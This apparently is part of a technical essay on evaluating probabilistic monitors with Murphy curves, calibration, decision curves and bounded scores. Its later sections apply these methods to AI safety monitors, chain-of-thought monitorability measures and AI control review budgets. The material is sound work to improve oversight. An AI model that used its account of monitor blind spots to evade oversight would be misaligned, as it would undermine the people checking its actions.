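| Purely statistical model | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.188 |

The uncorrected ensemble scored worst, although only the statistical model discriminated better than it did. Recalibration would have moved the ensemble from last place to second.

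The last column is somewhat optimistic because the PAV corrections were fitted and scored on the same days. MCB has a related bias. In a finite sample, the observed frequencies will differ by chance from the probabilities of even a monitor that is perfectly calibrated in the long run, and PAV treats some of that difference as miscalibration.

Because the decomposition works for each elementary score, an evaluator can also plot MCB and DSC against θ. The plot shows which deployers lose from bad calibration. A company that considers a miss 100 times as bad as a false alarm has little reason to care whether the monitor's score should have been 0.7 or 0.9.

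### Why calibrated monitors' curves cross equally often

Dimitriadis and colleagues, whose paper introduced the example of the two evenly spread monitors, recommend plotting Murphy curves, ROC curves and calibration curves side by side, an arrangement they call a triptych. They support this recommendation with three results about how the plots are related.

Recalibrating a miscalibrated forecast improves its Murphy curve. This result is credited to Schervish (1989) and to Holzmann and Eulert (2014). A perfectly recalibrated monitor is the ideal forecast for someone who sees only the original score, so it dominates the original monitor.

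The second result, which is new, is that if two monitors are both calibrated, their Murphy curves cross exactly as many times as their ROC curves. Let A(x) be the share of actions to which monitor A gives a probability of at most x, and let B(x) be the same share for monitor B. The proof relies on a plot of both as rising curves in a square, with x on the horizontal axis.

Start with the Murphy curves. Flagging every action costs θ(1 − o) on average, where o is the base rate. If a calibrated monitor gives an action a probability x below θ, leaving it alone saves θ − x on average. Adding up these savings gives

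s_A(θ) = θ(1 − o) − ∫₀^θ A(x) dx,

and therefore

s_A(θ) − s_B(θ) = ∫₀^θ [B(x) − A(x)] dx.

The difference between the Murphy curves at θ is the area between A(x) and B(x) to the left of θ, counted as negative where A(x) is higher.

For the ROC curves, suppose each monitor leaves alone the same share c of actions, those to which it assigns the lowest probabilities of being dangerous. The monitor that misses fewer dangerous actions then has higher recall and a lower false positive rate. A calibrated monitor's expected number of misses is the sum of the probabilities of the actions it leaves alone. In the picture, the difference between the two monitors' expected misses is the area between the same two curves below height c, instead of to the left of θ.

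One comparison therefore adds up the area from left to right and the other from bottom to top. Wherever A(x) and B(x) intersect, both comparisons have added up the same regions, so both differences have the same value. Between two neighbouring intersections, each difference only rises or only falls, so it changes sign there exactly when its values at the two ends have opposite signs. Those end values are the same for both differences, so the number of crossings is equal.

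Their Scenario B is an example with two crossings. The true probabilities are again spread evenly between 0 and 1. Monitor A reports them exactly below 1/4 and above 3/4, but reports 1/2 for everything in between. Monitor B does the opposite. It is exact between 1/4 and 3/4, and reports 1/8 for everything below that range and 7/8 for everything above it. Both are calibrated, since each rounded value is the average of the probabilities it replaces. Their mean elementary scores are:

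| θ | A miss is this many times as bad as a false alarm | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 7 | 0.055 | 0.063 |
| 1/4 | 3 | 0.094 | 0.094 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 0.156 | 0.125 |
| 3/4 | 1/3 | 0.094 | 0.094 |
| 7/8 | 1/7 | 0.055 | 0.063 |

The Murphy curves cross at θ = 1/4 and θ = 3/4. The ROC curves also cross twice, once where both monitors flag exactly the actions above 3/4 (false positive rate 6.25%, recall 43.75%) and once where both flag exactly those above 1/4 (false positive rate 56.25%, recall 93.75%). Monitor B has the better Brier score (0.169 against 0.177), but monitor A is better for every deployer who considers a miss more than three times as bad as a false alarm.

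The theorem gives only the number of crossings, not their location. Two calibrated monitors have the same expected loss at θ when a single line with the matching slope touches both ROC curves, though not necessarily where the curves cross. The narrow and broad monitors from earlier sections have hulls that cross at a false positive rate of about 3.7%, but the line that touches both runs from the narrow monitor's point (0% false positives, 50% recall) to the broad monitor's (7.1%, 100%). Its slope is about 7.1, which at a base rate of 1% corresponds to θ = 1/15, where the Murphy curves cross.

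The third result concerns sharpness, another name for the convex order from the previous section. A sharper forecast has probabilities closer to 0 and 1. Krüger and Ziegel showed that one calibrated forecast is sharper than another if and only if its Murphy curve is better at every threshold. Dimitriadis and colleagues proved the same for the ROC curve. In Scenario B, neither monitor is sharper, because each is more precise in a different range.

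Evaluators can use this to diagnose why two Murphy curves cross. If one monitor's ROC hull lies above the other's throughout, bad calibration must be the cause, because recalibration would remove the crossing. If the hulls also cross, the Murphy curves will still cross after recalibration.

### Solar flares and a crossing caused by bad calibration

Dimitriadis and colleagues applied these methods to forecasts of solar flares, which can disrupt communications on Earth. Forecasters had stated the probability that a flare of at least a certain strength would occur the next day. The comparison covers 577 days in 2016 and 2017 for which all nine forecasts were available. Flares occurred on 30.3% of them. Four of the forecasts had the following scores:

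| Source | Brier score | MCB | DSC | Log score | Brier score after recalibration | Log score after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) | 0.144 | 0.006 | 0.073 | 0.449 | 0.138 | 0.423 |
| Royal Observatory of Belgium (SIDC) | 0.172 | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.515 | 0.158 | 0.479 |
| Korean Space Weather Agency (ASSA) | 0.184 | 0.007 | 0.035 | infinite | 0.176 | 0.529 |
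| Trinity College Dublin (MCSTAT) | 0.193 | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.587 | 0.159 | 0.486 |

(MCB and DSC refer to the Brier score.) NOAA was both well calibrated and the best at discriminating, and it dominated ASSA.

MCSTAT and ASSA are harder to compare because their Murphy curves cross. MCSTAT had the lower curve for θ up to about 0.30, and ASSA had the lower one above 0.50. As a result, ASSA can have the better Brier score while MCSTAT has the better log score.

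The decomposition explains why the curves cross. MCSTAT discriminated better than ASSA, but its probabilities were too high. Overstated probabilities cause needless alarms, which carry a large penalty at high θ and a small one at low θ. ASSA was well calibrated but discriminated worst of the four. After PAV made the ROC curves concave, MCSTAT's lay above ASSA's throughout. By the sharpness theorem, the recalibrated MCSTAT would have dominated ASSA on these days, and the Brier and log scores would both have ranked it first. A user who could recalibrate would have no reason to choose ASSA, even with θ above 0.50.

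Stronger flares are closer to the problem of AI monitoring because they are rarer, occurring on only 3.5% of the 431 days for which 17 forecasts were available. MCSTAT again discriminated well but overstated the probabilities, and ASSA again discriminated badly. Most of the 17 forecasts had a worse log score than a constant forecast of the base rate. The best Brier score by far belonged to NICT, a Japanese institute that stated only probabilities of 0 and 1. Of the four forecasts plotted, NICT's also had the lowest Murphy curve at most values of θ, although its log score was infinite. A monitor that returns only verdicts can therefore be better for most deployers than one that returns badly calibrated probabilities.

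### Crossings that remain, and crossings that bad calibration hides

The narrow and broad monitors are already calibrated, so recalibration cannot remove their crossing at θ = 1/15. The crossing reflects a difference in discrimination.

*Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) gives an even smaller example with two forecasters and ten events, five of which happen. The first forecaster states 1/5 for five events, of which one happens, and 4/5 for the other five, of which four happen. The second states 1/2 six times, 0 twice and 1 twice. Both are perfectly calibrated. The second has the better Brier score, 0.15 against 0.16 (Foster and Hart use a version that doubles both figures). The first has the better spherical score, another proper score, which gives θ near 1/2 almost three times as much weight as θ near 0 or 1. The rankings differ because the forecasters' Murphy curves cross at 1/3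 and 2/3, and the first forecaster is better in between.

Foster and Hart also prove that if miscalibration is close to zero under the Brier score, it is close to zero under every bounded proper score. Developers can therefore fix calibration without knowing how much each kind of error matters to their customers. The example shows that no such rule holds for discrimination.

Bad calibration can also hide a crossing. Suppose the broad monitor reported 0.07 instead of 0 for the 9,200 actions it considers safest, and still reported 0.125 for the other 800. Deployers with θ below 0.07 would flag everything, and the narrow monitor would dominate. A buyer who looked only at the Murphy diagram would reject the broad monitor for every use. But the broad monitor would still rank the actions in the same order, so recalibration would restore its advantage at low θ. Evaluators should compare the recalibrated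 curves even when the original ones do not cross.

### Labelled data for recalibration

Recalibration requires actions that someone has labelled as dangerous or harmless. Berta and colleagues point out that the usual method assumes these examples come from the same distribution as the cases the classifier will face later. Developers normally set the examples aside from the training data, so when labels are scarce, calibration leaves fewer of them for improving the monitor. Developers also have to recalibrate the monitor each time they retrain it.

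PAV works fairly well with limited data. Berta and colleagues compared it with fixed bins on a classifier of forest types. As the fixed bins became narrower, they began to overfit the calibration data, and the log score on new data got worse. PAV avoided this because it requires probabilities to rise with the score. But it can still be overconfident at the extremes. In the example with 15 actions, it gives the top group a probability of 1 based on two actions. A harmless action with a score of 0.85 would then receive an infinite log score.

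The number of examples PAV needs also depends on how many values the score can take. Dimitriadis and colleagues report that when scores can take any value, PAV's error shrinks with the cube root of the number of examples, so halving the error takes about eight times as many. When scores have only a few possible values, such as severity grades from 1 to 10, it takes about four times as many. In both cases, the examples must include dangerous actions, which are often scarce.

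Test sets usually contain a much larger share of dangerous actions than ordinary traffic does. If nothing else differs, a developer can correct for this without new labels. Fawcett and Niculescu-Mizil show that the odds of danger in each PAV group equal the slope of its segment of the ROC hull multiplied by o/(1 − o), where o is the base rate of dangerous actions. The group with probability 3/4 in the example has a slope of 2, so at a base rate of one in 1,000 its probability would be only about 0.2%. But the slopes stay the same only if both the dangerous and the harmless actions in deployment resemble those in the test set. If agents start to misbehave in new ways, the developer needs new labelled examples.

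## Limiting the comparison to plausible cost ratios, 2006–2026

A monitor dominates another only if it does at least as well at every θ from 0 to 1, but no real group of deployers covers that whole range. If every likely deployer considers a miss at least 19 times as bad as a false alarm, only values of θ up to 0.05 matter. The Murphy curves of the narrow and broad monitors cross at θ = 1/15, outside that range, so the broad monitor is better for all of these deployers. Medical statisticians have compared diagnostic tests over limited ranges since 2006, and computer scientists have recently worked out how to average proper scores over such ranges.

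### Decision curves and net benefit

Vickers and Elkin introduced this approach in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). They started from a threshold, the probability of disease at which a patient would just accept treatment, which shows how the patient weighs missing a disease against treating one needlessly. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer has a threshold of θ = 10%, and so considers a missed cancer nine times as bad as a needless biopsy.

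Net benefit counts the true positives and subtracts the false alarms, after converting them into the same unit. For n actions with TP true positives and FP false alarms,

NB(θ) = TP/n − (FP/n) × θ/(1 − θ).

The factor θ/(1 − θ) equals 1/k when a miss is k times as bad as a false alarm. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) compares this factor to the exchange rate an importer needs to subtract costs in euros from income in dollars.

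The example monitor from the first section catches 80 dangerous actions among 10,000 and raises 495 false alarms. At θ = 0.05 its net benefit is 80 − 495/19 = 53.9 per 10,000 actions, so it is worth as much as a monitor that catches about 54 dangerous actions with no false alarms. Murphy's measure of value was 51.25 for the same monitor because it is in units of the whole loss L, while net benefit is in units of L − C, the amount saved by stopping a dangerous action.

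A decision curve plots net benefit against θ, alongside two baselines: treating nobody, which has a net benefit of zero, and treating everybody, which has a positive net benefit only when θ is below the base rate. In the example, flagging every action at θ = 0.05 gives a net benefit of 100 − 9,900/19 = −421. A model is worth using only where its curve is above both baselines.

Vickers and colleagues illustrate this with hypothetical data on men with a raised result on a blood test, 10% of whom have high-grade prostate cancer. A statistical model has the highest net benefit at every threshold above 2 or 3%. Below that, biopsying everyone is slightly better. A prostate biopsy is painful and can cause sepsis, so a threshold of 2% would be hard to justify, and they conclude that doctors should use the model. Such a low threshold might be reasonable for a skin biopsy, which is much safer. Their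 plot stops at 20% because they think nobody should require a higher risk of this cancer before accepting a biopsy.

If one option is best over the whole reasonable range, doctors can use it without asking about each patient's preferences. If the best option depends on θ, Vickers and colleagues would usually conclude that the model's benefit is unproven, or that it is useful only for people with certain preferences. They also warn against choosing a threshold because the model performs well there. Some researchers found that a model was superior between 30% and 40% and then advised patients to adopt a threshold in that range, although a model's performance is no guide to how much a patient minds surgery.

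They also see little role for significance tests here. Someone choosing between two bus routes should take the one with the shorter average journey, even if the difference is not statistically significant. This reasoning makes sense for a company choosing its first monitor from two that cost the same, but a company that would have to replace a working monitor has more reason to ask for stronger evidence.

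Decision curves are now common in medicine. *Optimizing Clinical Decision Making with Decision Curve Analysis* reports that a PubMed search found more than 3,400 results for the term in 2022 alone.

### The objection to the Brier score

Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, consider cancer patients whose disease may have spread to nearby lymph nodes, as it has in 20% of them. Removing the nodes is relatively harmless, while missing the spread leads to a recurrence. Assel and colleagues compare two yes-or-no tests:

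| | Sensitive test | Specific test |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 95% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 50% | 5% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Net benefit at θ = 0.05 | 0.169 | 0.098 |
| Net benefit at θ = 0.10 | 0.146 | 0.096 |
| Net benefit at θ = 0.20 | 0.090 | 0.090 |

A surgeon who considers missing the spread of disease 19 times as bad as operating needlessly should use the sensitive test, but the specific test has a much better Brier score. These scores treat a positive result as a probability of 1 and a negative result as 0. Using the observed frequency of disease for each result instead narrows the gap, but the specific test still scores better, at 0.117 against 0.139 (lower is better).

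Assel and colleagues attribute the problem to the Brier score's dependence on how common the disease is, but the score's weighting over θ explains it more directly. The two tests are equally good at θ = 0.20, with the sensitive test better below that value and the specific test better above it. Because the Brier score spreads its weight evenly over θ, 80% of the weight falls where the specific test is better. Flores and colleagues also interpret the objection in terms of weighting, as a complaint that the Brier score averages over cost ratios no clinician would find plausible.

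The objection applies only to decisions about clinical use. Assel and colleagues have used the Brier score themselves in early model building. They also admit that the range of thresholds for net benefit is subjective, but reply that nobody can act on a predicted risk without making such a judgement. *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently* (Assel and Vickers, 2025) extends the criticism to F1, a popular measure that combines precision and recall. In its cancer example, F1 was highest for a more specific test, although a missed cancer could be fatal.

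### Brier and log scores over an interval

Flores and colleagues reply that the fault lies in the range, and that a proper score can be restricted to the range that matters. They first show that net benefit is a rescaled elementary score. If s(θ) is the mean elementary score and o the base rate, then

NB(θ) = o − s(θ)/(1 − θ).

At any single θ, the monitor with the lower elementary score therefore has the higher net benefit. The two measures can rank monitors differently when averaged over several values of θ, because dividing by 1 − θ gives more weight to high thresholds. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, also find that the same model is always best on both measures at a single threshold, but warn that averaging either measure requires further assumptions.

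Those assumptions are about what stays the same across deployers. Net benefit gives every true positive a value of 1, whatever θ is. The elementary score fixes the loss from an undetected danger and lets the loss from intervening vary. Flores and colleagues prefer the elementary score for prostate cancer screening, where patients may agree on the value of survival but disagree about how bad the side effects of treatment are. It would also suit teams in one company that would lose equally from a leaked password but differ in how much they lose from an interruption.

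*Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) nevertheless uses the area under the net benefit curve from 0 to 1 as its single measure. This requires assuming that all predicted probabilities stay below some limit less than 1, because the penalty for a false alarm grows without bound as θ approaches 1. Averaging net benefit makes little difference at low thresholds, changing the relative weights by only about 5% between θ = 0.001 and θ = 0.05.

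To average the elementary score evenly between θ = a and θ = b, first move every probability outside the interval to its nearest end. Call the result clip(p), so that clip(p) is a if p is below a, b if p is above b, and p otherwise. Do the same to the outcome y. The average is then

[(y − clip(p))² − (y − clip(y))²] / (2(b − a)).

For a harmless action the numerator is clip(p)² − a². This is twice the integral of θ from a to clip(p), which covers exactly the deployers in the interval who would raise a false alarm. (Flores and colleagues print the formula without the 2, as they do for the unrestricted Brier score.)

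For the two lymph node tests, over the interval from 0.05 to 0.20, the penalty is (0.20² − 0.05²)/0.30 = 0.125 for a false alarm and (0.95² − 0.80²)/0.30 = 0.875 for a miss. The sensitive test gives false alarms for 40% of all patients and misses 1%, so its score is 0.40 × 0.125 + 0.01 × 0.875 = 0.059. The specific test gives false alarms for 4% and misses 10%, so its score is 0.093. The sensitive test now has the better score, as Assel and colleagues wanted.

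Flores and colleagues recomputed the whole comparison with a million simulated patients. The bounded Brier score ranked the options in almost the same order as net benefit at the 5% threshold. The main exception was treating everyone, which does well at 5% but has no net benefit at 20%. The simulation does not match the original exactly. It gives the model labelled "well calibrated" a worse Brier score than one that underestimates risk, which should not happen with a proper score when the two models rank patients identically. The two yes-or-no tests are better evidence because anyone can check their scores by hand.

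The bounded log score is likewise the log score of clip(p) minus the log score of clip(y), divided by the difference between the log-odds of b and a. (The printed theorem has the sign reversed.) It spreads its weight evenly over the log-odds of θ within the interval. It also avoids the infinite penalties that affected the solar flare forecasts, because clipping raises a probability of 0 to a. Like the elementary score, both bounded scores are proper but not strictly proper, since for a given outcome all probabilities below a get the same score, as do all those above b.

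### The breast cancer example

Doctors can prescribe tamoxifen to prevent breast cancer in women at high risk, but guidelines differ on how high the risk must be. An older standard was 1.66%, the US Preventive Services Task Force now recommends 3%, and other publications use 2%. These thresholds imply that missing a cancer is roughly 30 to 60 times as bad as treating a woman needlessly.

Flores and colleagues compared four models on data from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium. The three conventional models were a logistic regression with breast density, a logistic regression without it, and an XGBoost model, which combines many decision trees. The fourth was an XGBoost model modified to use a decision threshold of 2% during training.

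| | Three conventional models | Model trained for a 2% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.574 to 0.606 | 0.591 |
| Brier score | 0.0263 | 0.0415 |
| Log score | 0.155 to 0.156 | 0.193 |
| Bounded Brier score, 1.66% to 3% | 0.000662 | 0.000545 |
| Bounded log score, 1.66% to 3% | 0.0153 | 0.0123 |

The modified model had by far the worst Brier and log scores over the full range but the best over the guidelines' range. Flores and colleagues report that moderate changes to the bounds did not affect this ranking. The result is not very surprising, since they had trained the model for a threshold inside the guidelines' range, but someone who looked only at the usual scores would have discarded the model.

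The two baselines of decision curve analysis, treating everyone and treating no one, would have been useful here. The conventional models' Brier scores suggest that about 2.7% of the cases were cancers. If so, giving the drug to every woman would score about 0.00061 on the table's bounded Brier scale (which apparently omits the division by b − a). That is better than the three conventional models and only about a tenth worse than the modified one. A model can have the best bounded score of those compared and still not be worth using.

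### Independent decisions and fixed quotas

Bounded scores assume that flagging one action does not affect whether the deployer can flag another. This is usually true of a monitor that blocks commands automatically, but it is not true of a team that can review only a fixed number of cases, because every transcript the team reads takes the place of another.

Suppose the team reviews exactly K actions, T of which turn out to be dangerous, and the monitor scored P dangerous actions in total. The team then has K − T false alarms and P − T misses, so the total elementary score is

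θ(K − T) + (1 − θ)(P − T) = θK + (1 − θ)P − T.

Only T depends on the monitor, so neither the cost ratio nor the monitor's calibration affects the ranking. The best monitor is the one with the largest number of dangerous actions among the K it scores highest. Flores and colleagues point out that precision and recall among the top K give the same ranking, since both are T divided by a constant.

Anthropic's reviewers, who read only a tiny fraction of the transcripts that the company's monitors flag, seem close to this situation. Hospitals have similar limits. *Beyond predictive metrics* simulates a provider who can take on only the two highest-ranked patients each day. In *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, Singh, Shah and Vickers show how to calculate net benefit when resources are limited.

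Whether the narrow or broad monitor is better depends on the review quota. With 50 reviews for 10,000 actions, the narrow monitor finds 50 dangerous actions, while the broad one finds about 6 because its 800 highest-scoring actions are tied. With 800 reviews, the narrow monitor finds about 54 and the broad one finds all 100. They perform equally well at about 415 reviews. A safety team with few reviewers should therefore choose the narrow monitor, even if it considers a miss 100 times as bad as a false alarm, although with unlimited reviewers it should choose the broad one.

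A quota of K reviews matters only while more than K cases are worth reviewing. In a quiet week, the reviewers may reach transcripts that are too unlikely to be dangerous to be worth reading, and θ then determines where they should stop. Over a longer period, the company can also hire more reviewers, and how many it should hire depends on θ.

Flores and colleagues use this distinction to recommend measures. For independent decisions they suggest net benefit if the threshold is known and the Brier or log score if it is uncertain. For quotas they suggest precision or recall among the top K if K is known and AUROC if it varies. They then compared these recommendations with the measures in the 2,610 conference papers they had surveyed:

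| Share of papers with yes-or-no classifiers | ICML (machine learning) | FAccT (fairness and accountability) | CHIL (health) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 55.8% | 61.3% | 33.6% |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 8.7% | 2.9% | 27.7% |

AUROC appeared in 78.8% of the health papers, and fewer than 15% of papers used proper scores. Flores and colleagues believe that most real applications involve independent decisions with uncertain thresholds, which would make the least used measures the most suitable. They used a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, for the counting, confirmed the overall pattern with a stronger model, and checked a handful of papers by hand. Their claim about applications has weaker support. The stronger model's results suggested that nearly all the decisions were independent, but the researchers left this out of their summary because it required more complex reasoning.

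### Partial AUROC

An older way to limit the range is partial AUROC, which McClish proposed in 1989. It averages recall over a range of false positive rates, such as 0 to 5%, instead of over all of them. The same false positive rate can correspond to very different cost ratios for different monitors, so limiting the false positive rate is not the same as limiting θ.

For false positive rates up to 5%, average recall is 51% for the narrow monitor and 35% for the broad one, if ties are broken at random. The narrow monitor has the higher average for any limit up to about 7%. But deployers who mind misses more than 14 times as much as false alarms are better off with the broad monitor, used at a false positive rate of 7.1%, where it catches everything. A 5% limit excludes that point, so an evaluator who considers only low false positive rates, intending to be cautious, can pick the monitor that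 is worse for the deployers most concerned about misses.

Flores and colleagues object that nobody has explained why averaging evenly over false positive rates should be meaningful. They also derive a version of AUROC restricted to an interval of thresholds, but recommend against it. It requires calibrated scores, and the weights within the interval still depend on the monitor's own scores, which was Hand's objection to the full AUROC.

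Partial AUROC makes more sense for quotas on flags. When danger is rare, nearly all flags are false alarms, so a limit on the false positive rate is almost the same as a limit on the number of flags. A company that doesn't yet know how many reviewers it will have could reasonably average a monitor's performance over a range of such limits.

### Choosing the interval

Vickers and colleagues want researchers to agree on a reasonable range of thresholds before they look at the curves. Flores and colleagues suggest asking below what threshold the harm of intervening outweighs any realistic benefit, and above what threshold the required certainty is more than any patient would demand. They think experts can answer these questions more easily than they can choose the shape of a Beta distribution, as the H-measure requires. Loveday and colleagues similarly argue that each threshold should be weighted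 by its importance to a forecast's users.

For AI monitors, this suggests that deployers should choose the interval rather than the vendor, because deployers know what an interruption costs them and the vendor benefits if its product wins. But deployers may not be the right people to set the lower end alone. A patient bears the consequences of both a missed cancer and a needless biopsy, whereas a company bears the cost of its false alarms but the public would bear most of the harm if a monitor missed a request for help with a biological weapon. The company's preferred interval could therefore start at too high a θ.

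Someone could also manipulate the result by choosing the interval after seeing the curves. The next table gives the average total elementary score for 10,000 actions under three intervals that would all be easy to defend.

| Weighting | Narrow monitor | Broad monitor | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even over θ from 0.01 to 0.10 | 47.3 | 38.5 | Broad |
| Even over θ from 0.01 to 0.20 | 44.8 | 61.7 | Narrow |
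| Even over the log-odds of θ from 0.01 to 0.20 | 46.7 | 41.6 | Broad |

Raising the interval's upper end from 0.10 to 0.20 includes deployers who consider a miss only 4 to 9 times as bad as a false alarm, which reverses the ranking. Keeping the same interval but switching from the bounded Brier score to the bounded log score reverses it again. A vendor of either monitor could therefore find a reasonable-looking average that favours its own product.

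The breast cancer interval is less open to this suspicion because its bounds came from published guidelines. Most uses of AI monitors have no such guidelines, so an evaluator should publish the interval and the weighting before scoring the monitors. Publishing the full Murphy curves afterwards would let readers check whether the ranking depends on the bounds, and would let a deployer whose θ is outside the interval see which monitor to use.

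## How AI monitors are scored, 2023–2026

Researchers who publish AI monitors rarely say which cost ratios they have in mind. They report one or two standard measures, each of which depends on an assumption about costs, the base rate of danger or the number of false alarms a deployer can tolerate. The choice of measure can change which monitor scores better. Of the two versions of Claude Code's auto mode classifier, the fast stage alone has the higher recall (93.4%, compared with 83% for the full pipeline), but the full pipeline has the lower false positive rate (0.4%, compared with 8.5%).

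| Measure | Full pipeline | Fast stage alone | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, if half of all actions are dangerous | 0.905 | 0.925 | Fast stage |
| F1, if one action in 1,000 is dangerous | 0.285 | 0.022 | Full pipeline |
| g-mean² | 0.827 | 0.855 | Fast stage |
| Recall with at most 1% false positives | 83% | not available | Full pipeline |
| Recall with at most 10% false positives | 83% | 93.4% | Fast stage |

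### AUROC and low false positive rates

AUROC needs neither a threshold nor a base rate, so a team can compute it on any labelled test set, even one in which half the cases are attacks. But it averages recall evenly over all false positive rates, and 90% of its weight lies where the monitor would interrupt more than one harmless action in ten. (Hand's objection, that the implied cost ratios differ between monitors, comes on top of this.)

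Two monitors with an AUROC of 0.55 can catch very different shares of attacks at a false positive rate of 0.1%. A monitor that recognises a tenth of all attacks with certainty and scores everything else at random catches about 10% of attacks. A monitor that gives attacks slightly higher scores on average, with scores for attacks and non-attacks following bell curves of equal width, catches about 0.2%.

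In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic compared low-compute probes with separate classifiers for detecting requests for help with biological weapons, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. They averaged recall over false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, because they considered ordinary AUROC unreliable at low false positive rates and recall at a single false positive rate too noisy. This "log-space AUROC" gives the range from 0.1% to 1% the same weight as the range from 1% to 10%.

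Log-space AUROC reverses the AUROC ranking of the narrow and broad monitors from earlier sections, scoring the narrow one 0.51 and the broad one 0.29. At a base rate of 1%, this ranking would mislead most safety deployers, because the broad monitor is better for anyone who considers a miss more than 14 times as bad as a false alarm. If only one action in 10,000 is dangerous and the error rates stay the same, that threshold rises to about 1,400 times, and the log-space ranking would suit many more safety deployers. The measure therefore makes most sense for very rare dangers, which is how Cunningham and colleagues used it.

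### F1 and the base rate

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. With TP true positives, FP false alarms and FN misses,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

In terms of recall R, false positive rate F and base rate o, this becomes

F1 = 2oR / (o(1 + R) + (1 − o)F).

The blog post *CoT monitorability* uses this formula to argue against F1. In its example, five AI models misbehave at different rates, and the same monitor watches each with a recall of 99% and a false positive rate of 1%. F1 is 0.99 for a model that misbehaves 90% of the time and 0.66 for one that misbehaves 1% of the time. (The post gives 0.33 for the second model, but its formula gives 0.66.) The monitor is equally good at catching misbehavior in both models, but a reader could conclude from the lower F1 that the second is harder to monitor. F1 can also be high for a useless monitor. If 99.9% of cases are dangerous, a monitor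 that flags everything has an F1 of nearly 1.

It is reasonable for a deployer that F1 falls as danger becomes rarer, because reviewers then see more false alarms per correct flag. But test sets contain far more danger than ordinary traffic, so they produce higher F1 scores. The example monitor from the first section, with 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate, has an F1 of 0.24 at a base rate of 1% and 0.86 on a balanced test set.

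Maximising F1 also implicitly sets how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. F1 is twice the number of dangerous actions flagged, divided by the sum of all flags and all dangerous actions. Flagging one more action, with probability p of being dangerous, adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 only if p is more than half the current F1. The threshold that maximises F1 is therefore half the highest F1 the monitor can reach. If that maximum is 0.9, the threshold is 0.45, which suits a deployer who considers a miss 1.2 times as bad as a false alarm. If the maximum is 0.2, the threshold is 0.1, which suits a deployer who considers a miss 9 times as bad. A team that tunes two monitors for F1 therefore gives misses less weight for the monitor with the higher maximum F1.

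### g-mean² and the monitorability of AI models

Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI proposed g-mean² in 2025 as a measure that avoids the base rate. In its simplest form it is recall times the true negative rate, the share of harmless cases that the monitor leaves alone:

g-mean² = R(1 − F).

A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0. *CoT monitorability* argues that this formula isn't uniquely suitable, and that any symmetrical combination of the two rates would also be unaffected by the base rate.

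OpenAI wanted to compare AI models rather than monitors. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act, and a monitor can read it for signs of misbehaviour. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) uses g-mean² to track models through training and treats monitorability as a property of the model that produces the reasoning. How often that model misbehaves is a separate question, so it makes sense to exclude it from the score.

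A company choosing a monitor for one system has to consider the base rate of dangerous actions, which g-mean² leaves out. For monitors with low error rates, g-mean² falls by about the same amount whether recall drops by one percentage point or the false positive rate rises by one. If 100 of 100,000 actions are dangerous, the first change means one more miss and the second means 999 more false alarms. Ranking monitors by g-mean² therefore amounts to treating a miss as about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. This ratio depends on the base rate, and would be about 100 if 1% of actions were dangerous and about 1 on a balanced test set.

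*CoT monitorability* acknowledges a related weakness. A monitor that catches 64% of misbehaviour with no false alarms has the same g-mean² as one that catches 80% but falsely flags 20% of safe actions. The post's concern is that the first monitor misses 36% of misbehaviour. But if one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the second monitor is better only for deployers who consider a miss more than about 1,250 times as bad as a false alarm.

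Experiments on chains of thought often use a more complicated version. Researchers add a hint to a question, see whether the model gives the hinted answer, and ask a monitor whether the hint influenced it. They can't tell whether the model would have given a particular answer anyway, so they can't count how many influenced answers the monitor caught. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) follows OpenAI's way around this:

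1. Suppose that out of 1,000 questions, the model gives the hinted answer 200 times without the hint and 500 times with it.
2. At least 300 of the 500 answers are then due to the hint.
3. If the monitor flags 225 of the 500, the estimated recall is 225/300, or 75%.

*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out that this estimate is an upper bound, because the model may have given some of the flagged answers anyway. If the hint never turns the model away from the hinted answer, exactly 300 answers are due to the hint and 200 are not. The monitor might have flagged all 200 answers that were not due to the hint and only 25 of the 300 that were, in which case its true recall would be 8%. More data would not narrow this range, so the paper also computes the measure with the lower bound on recall.

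This version multiplies the estimated recall by the geometric mean of two true negative rates, one from questions without the hint and one from questions where the hint was present but the model didn't give the hinted answer. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* uses the simple product, so g-mean² figures from different papers are not always comparable. The product can also hide which rate caused a difference. In *Value Leakage* (2026), both true negative rates were at or near 1 for every model, so differences in g-mean² came mostly from the estimated recall. In three settings in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026), recall was 46, 11 and 42 percentage points higher with explicit nudges than with implicit ones, but g-mean² was only 0.33, 0.01 and 0.34 higher, partly because the harmless cases were harder to judge with explicit nudges.

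### Recall at a fixed false positive rate

A monitor paper can also limit the share of harmless cases that the monitor may flag and report recall at that limit. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) use a limit of 10% in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*. They reject F1 because benchmarks contain a far higher share of misuse than real traffic does, and they argue that deployers set thresholds based on how many flags they can review rather than on a target precision. A developer can also set such a threshold using only harmless traffic, which is plentiful.

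The limit does not depend on the base rate, but it allows more false alarms as traffic grows. A 10% limit would allow roughly five to ten million flags a week on Anthropic's agent transcripts, compared with the 100,000 that Pistillo and colleagues estimate. Research on AI control, which Pramod and colleagues cite as their model, used a budget of 2%.

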